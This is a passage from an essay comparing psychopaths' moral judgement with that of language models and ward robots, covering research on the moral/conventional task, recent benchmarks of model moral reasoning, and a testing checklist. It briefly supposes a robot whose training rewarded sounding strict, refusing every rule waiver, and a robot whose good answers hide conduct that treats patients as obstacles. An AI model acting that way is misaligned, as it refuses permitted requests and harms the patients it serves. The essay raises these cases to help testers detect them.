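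An earlier paper by Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. They argue that simple models of behaviour leave out features of ethical appraisal, including counterfactuals, or what would have happened in other circumstances. For example, two robots may have identical records of never pushing anyone, although one of them would push if it were running late and has always been on time. Most people would trust only the other robot in a crowded corridor.

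These arguments work well against a robot that learns only from what it sees on its own ward. They are weaker against a language model, whose training text contains many explanations of why people knock. If asked how to enter a deaf patient's room, the model would probably suggest using the light switch, and it would have learned this from data. But a robot running on the model might not take the patient's deafness into account unless prompted.

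A robot that acts on a norm's purpose can also misjudge when to follow the norm exactly. Nurses check a patient's wristband before giving him medicine, even if they have known him for weeks. The check protects patients partly because nobody is supposed to decide case by case whether it is necessary. A robot that skipped it for a familiar patient would understand the rule's purpose but not why people made it strict.

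### Psychopaths as a test case

Psychopaths typically reason normally and can say what society forbids, but they often do it anyway and show no guilt. They are therefore the nearest human comparison to a robot that has learned the rules without any concern for the people the rules protect.

In Blair's study, the psychopaths failed to distinguish moral from conventional transgressions. The ten offenders in the comparison group, who were also charged with murder or manslaughter, answered the moral/conventional task much as most adults do. Neil Levy took this as a reason to excuse psychopaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 2007 that, for a psychopath, hurting someone is no more wrong than double-parking or jumping a queue. In his view, someone who can't see what makes a moral norm moral bears much less responsibility for breaking it, and perhaps none.

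The psychopaths' answers don't quite fit this interpretation. If they had thought hitting was merely against the rules, they should have said it would be fine with permission. Instead, as Levy (2013) acknowledges in *Psychopaths and blame*, they tended to say that no transgression would be acceptable, whoever allowed it. Blair's explanation was that the prisoners hoped for early release and wanted to look reformed. Another possibility is that psychopaths regard every norm as moral.

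In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove offenders' incentive to look strict by telling them that half of the listed transgressions were wrong regardless of the rules. Nobody could then gain by condemning everything. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well offenders identified those transgressions, so the researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

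Levy objects that the new instructions changed the task. Blair had asked offenders for their own judgement, but the new instructions asked them to predict what most people would say. An anthropologist can accurately report which acts a community calls wrong without agreeing that any of them are. Levy holds that knowing something is wrong requires at least believing it, and being able to predict what other people call wrong doesn't show that someone believes it.

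The instructions also made the task easier. With 20 items, for example, someone who recognised the ten moral ones could fill in the rest by elimination. Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, as one would expect if the offenders were working out a pattern in how others speak. Although the total psychopathy score made no difference, offenders who scored higher on its emotional component did worse.

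Levy predicts that psychopaths would deny that some norms bind them if researchers asked the right questions and removed the incentive to make a good impression. The 2012 study did not test this, so it does not show whether psychopaths have moral knowledge.

### Partial competence

Victor Kumar, who argued that moral judgement is a natural kind, thinks philosophers have read too much into Blair's results. On his account, psychopaths have a partial grasp of moral concepts and make what he calls "proto moral judgments".

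Other findings suggest that any impairment is partial. In a study of young people that Levy describes, those high in psychopathy could tell moral from conventional transgressions by the meaning of the words, but not reliably by authority independence. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits in members of the public affected their judgements about frightening people but had little effect on their judgements about injuring them. The researchers suggest that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for a victim's distress.

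Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reviewed studies that used the moral/conventional task and five other tools. They concluded in 2013 that any deficits in psychopaths' moral judgement seem subtle, much subtler than their behaviour would suggest. Rosenberg Larsen, in *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?*, reports that researchers are increasingly abandoning theories that an emotional disorder impairs psychopaths' moral judgement, because psychopaths seem to judge properly.

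The gap between judgement and behaviour is the main warning for someone testing a robot. If people can answer moral questions almost normally and still treat others terribly, a robot's good answers are weak evidence of how it will behave.

Levy's objection about the anthropologist applies to anyone who passes the moral/conventional task, but it applies more strongly to language models than to prisoners, because the models' basic training consists of predicting what people write. The models that could say which phrases were "a matter of" morality have at least an anthropologist's knowledge, but that result doesn't show that they have more.

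Levy also points out that authority independence is common outside morality. A ward supervisor can't make a wet floor dry or a shove painless by saying so. A robot could know, as a plain fact about bodies, that a shove hurts whatever she says. To show that the robot treats the pain as a reason, a tester has to find out whether the pain changes what the robot does.

A failed test is just as ambiguous. A robot that refuses every waiver, including the one on greeting visitors, gives the same answers as Blair's prisoners. It may be unable to tell the two kinds of norm apart, or its training may have rewarded it for sounding strict. A tester could compare its answers with its conduct when strictness interferes with another task, such as when stopping to greet everyone makes it late with a patient's lunch. The tester should not tell the robot that half the rules are moral, as the 2012 study told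 its participants.

### How researchers assess language models

Most evidence for the moral competence of AI systems has come from people rating their answers, as in the modified moral Turing test that Aharoni and colleagues gave GPT-4. High ratings show that an explanation is persuasive, but a good anthropologist might also explain a group's moral norms persuasively without sharing them.

In early 2026, researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for better tests of moral competence. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, explained to UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service, that moral performance means producing appropriate outputs, while moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but thinks future ones might.

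The roadmap identifies several obstacles to testing for competence:

- **Memorised answers.** As with the classic stories about hitting and pyjamas, testers need cases that no one has published.
- **Brittleness.** Small changes in format can change a model's verdict. In one case, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.
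- **Context.** Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A tester should vary details of both kinds and see which ones change the verdict.
- **Pluralism.** Morality varies between cultures and areas of life, which a cleverer test can't fix. The roadmap's authors suggest that an international effort to develop tests for particular cultures may be necessary.

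On the ward, a tester could describe a robot that needs to move a patient's chair out of its way, then vary whether the patient is in pain, whether he has agreed, the colour of the chair and the day of the week. A competent system would respond to the first two changes and ignore the others. Passing wouldn't prove moral competence, because a system could just have learned which details usually matter to people. But a robot that passed with unfamiliar cases would at least be responding to the right features.

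#### Finding what matters

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can find the morally relevant features of a situation for themselves. Six models and a group of ordinary people read short stories. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, said why each mattered, reached a conclusion and named any further information they would want. Nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these five points.

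The first experiment used 12 stories from existing research, and no model did significantly worse than the human answers on any point. The second experiment used 12 new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details and avoided moral language. It also added answers from professional philosophers and used a new group of judges.

The published results are log-odds. A score of β means that a system would beat the human answer with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−β</sup>), so the scores for finding the relevant features translate into these chances of winning:

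| System | Existing stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Philosophers | Not tested | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal and conclude that ready-made stories leave a model with much less moral judgment to exercise. Once the morally relevant features had been identified, the models gave reasons and drew conclusions about as well as people did.

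The drop is real but modest. The stories differed in several ways at once, so the irrelevant details may not explain all of it. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers but used each model's first answer. GPT-4o had rewritten the new stories, which may have helped it keep up. The philosophers did no better than anyone else, so the judges may have rewarded clear writing more than moral skill. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

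#### Giving models the philosophers' task

Zhu and Lazar (2026) are more optimistic in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, although Lazar also worked on the previous study. They re-examined MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark for which philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. Leading models' free-form answers had met only about 60% to 75% of these criteria. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models had written something more like essays.

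The models therefore wrote checklists too. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, checklists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' free-form answers. Checklists from four small models covered 81% to 86%, compared with 53% to 58% for their free-form answers.

On 100 dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, checklists from 11 models contained 5,748 points that the philosophers missed, while the philosophers had 2,542 that the models missed. Nearly two-thirds of the difference came from points about framing the problem or giving practical advice. The two sides were about even on consequences, harms and benefits.

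Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' 11,450 criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own standards. After two models rewrote these criteria in more general terms, the average score for free-form answers rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

This is good evidence that the original scores understated what models know about moral problems. It is weaker evidence of competence, because a checklist can include every consideration without showing which should prevail. A model with only three billion parameters covered 81% of the philosophers' points, which suggests that naming considerations is easier than weighing them. More general criteria are also easier to meet, and no philosopher wrote free-form answers for comparison.

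Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could do well on their tests and still fail in messier situations. They cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. They also say their results don't settle whether a model reaches its judgements for the right sort of reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning models need in the real world.

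### Is reason-sensitive behaviour enough?

On a functional view, a system is morally competent if it reliably acts well in response to the considerations that matter, whether or not it feels anything. May's definition of competence fits this view, since it doesn't mention feelings. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* goes further than May about current systems, calling them "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

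The functional view requires more than conformity. A robot that merely conforms would copy staff who handle patients roughly, whereas one that responded to the patients' distress would not.

Critics argue that moral competence requires more than learned conformity. *Psychopathy, Empathy, and Moral Motivation* (Denham, 2011) examines the philosopher Iris Murdoch's claim that nobody can evaluate moral situations reliably and accurately without being morally responsive to them. On this view, moral judgement resembles perception. A nurse who cares about a patient may notice that he has stopped talking to visitors, while an indifferent colleague with equally good eyesight doesn't.

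If Murdoch is right that moral perception requires concern, systems without concern should do worst at noticing what matters. Three of the six models that Kilov and colleagues tested fell behind people at this, but the other three kept up, and there is no obvious reason to think that they cared more. If future robots notice as much as good nurses do, Murdoch's defenders will have to say either that the robots care or that concern isn't necessary.

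A second argument is about motivation. Internalists hold that a genuine moral judgement motivates the person who makes it, without any separate desire to do what is right. Externalists think motivation requires such a desire. Psychopaths look like counterexamples to internalism, since they call acts wrong and do them anyway. Internalists usually reply that psychopaths aren't making genuine moral judgements.

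An engineer could build a robot in which one program labels pushing as wrong, but the program that plans the robot's route never receives the label. An internalist would deny that this robot makes moral judgements. An externalist could say that it makes them but isn't moved by them, though both would tell the engineer to connect the two programs.

In the 2013 article, Levy himself argues that even if psychopaths know what morality requires, they deserve less than full blame if they learned it without appreciating what it is to cause someone distress. He adds that someone who doesn't understand what a person is and why persons matter cannot intend the kind of harm that only a person can suffer. He thinks psychopaths lack this understanding because they have trouble with mental time travel, the ability to imagine oneself in the past and future.

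If this is right, a robot with no such understanding could hardly deserve blame for shoving a patient, or much moral credit for holding back. The people who built it and put it on the ward would still be responsible for what it did. Other philosophers require less understanding before blaming psychopaths. Manuel Vargas and Shaun Nichols point out that we blame people for breaking mere conventions, and ask why knowing that an act is forbidden isn't enough for blame.

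Some people would also require sentience, the capacity to feel. In Turiel's account, the girl at the nursery school understands the victim's pain by remembering her own, which a robot that has never felt anything can't do. But the memory may not be essential. A person born unable to feel physical pain can presumably still learn why hitting is wrong, though she has felt other kinds of distress.

The functional view sets the right standard for a hospital deciding whether to let a robot near patients. Patients need the robot to notice their distress and stop. If a robot must have feelings to do this, robots without them will fail tests of that behavior. The comparison with psychopaths gives a reason to make those tests hard. A robot has no greed or taste for cruelty, but one whose only goal is to make deliveries can still treat a patient as an obstacle.

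Someone judging a norm-learning robot could use this checklist:

1. **Waive different rules.** Lift both a convention and a rule against harm, and give the robot a reason to break each.
2. **Separate harm from approval.** Include cases where staff accept something harmful. Test the duty to help as well, which Olson and Forbus's axioms mostly failed to protect.
3. **Change one detail at a time.** The robot should respond to a patient's pain or refusal, and ignore the weekday and the wording of the question.
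4. **Hide what matters.** Put the important fact among routine ones, and describe it without moral language.
5. **Defeat the purpose of a rule.** Use cases like the deaf patient's door, along with some, like the wristband check, where the robot should stick to the letter.
6. **Include harm without injury.** A robot that corners a frightened patient has done something wrong even if it never touches him.
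7. **Compare words with conduct.** Check whether the robot does what it says is right, and whether it behaves differently after it apologises.
8. **Report the results separately.** A high average could hide a robot that greets everyone perfectly and pushes when it is late.
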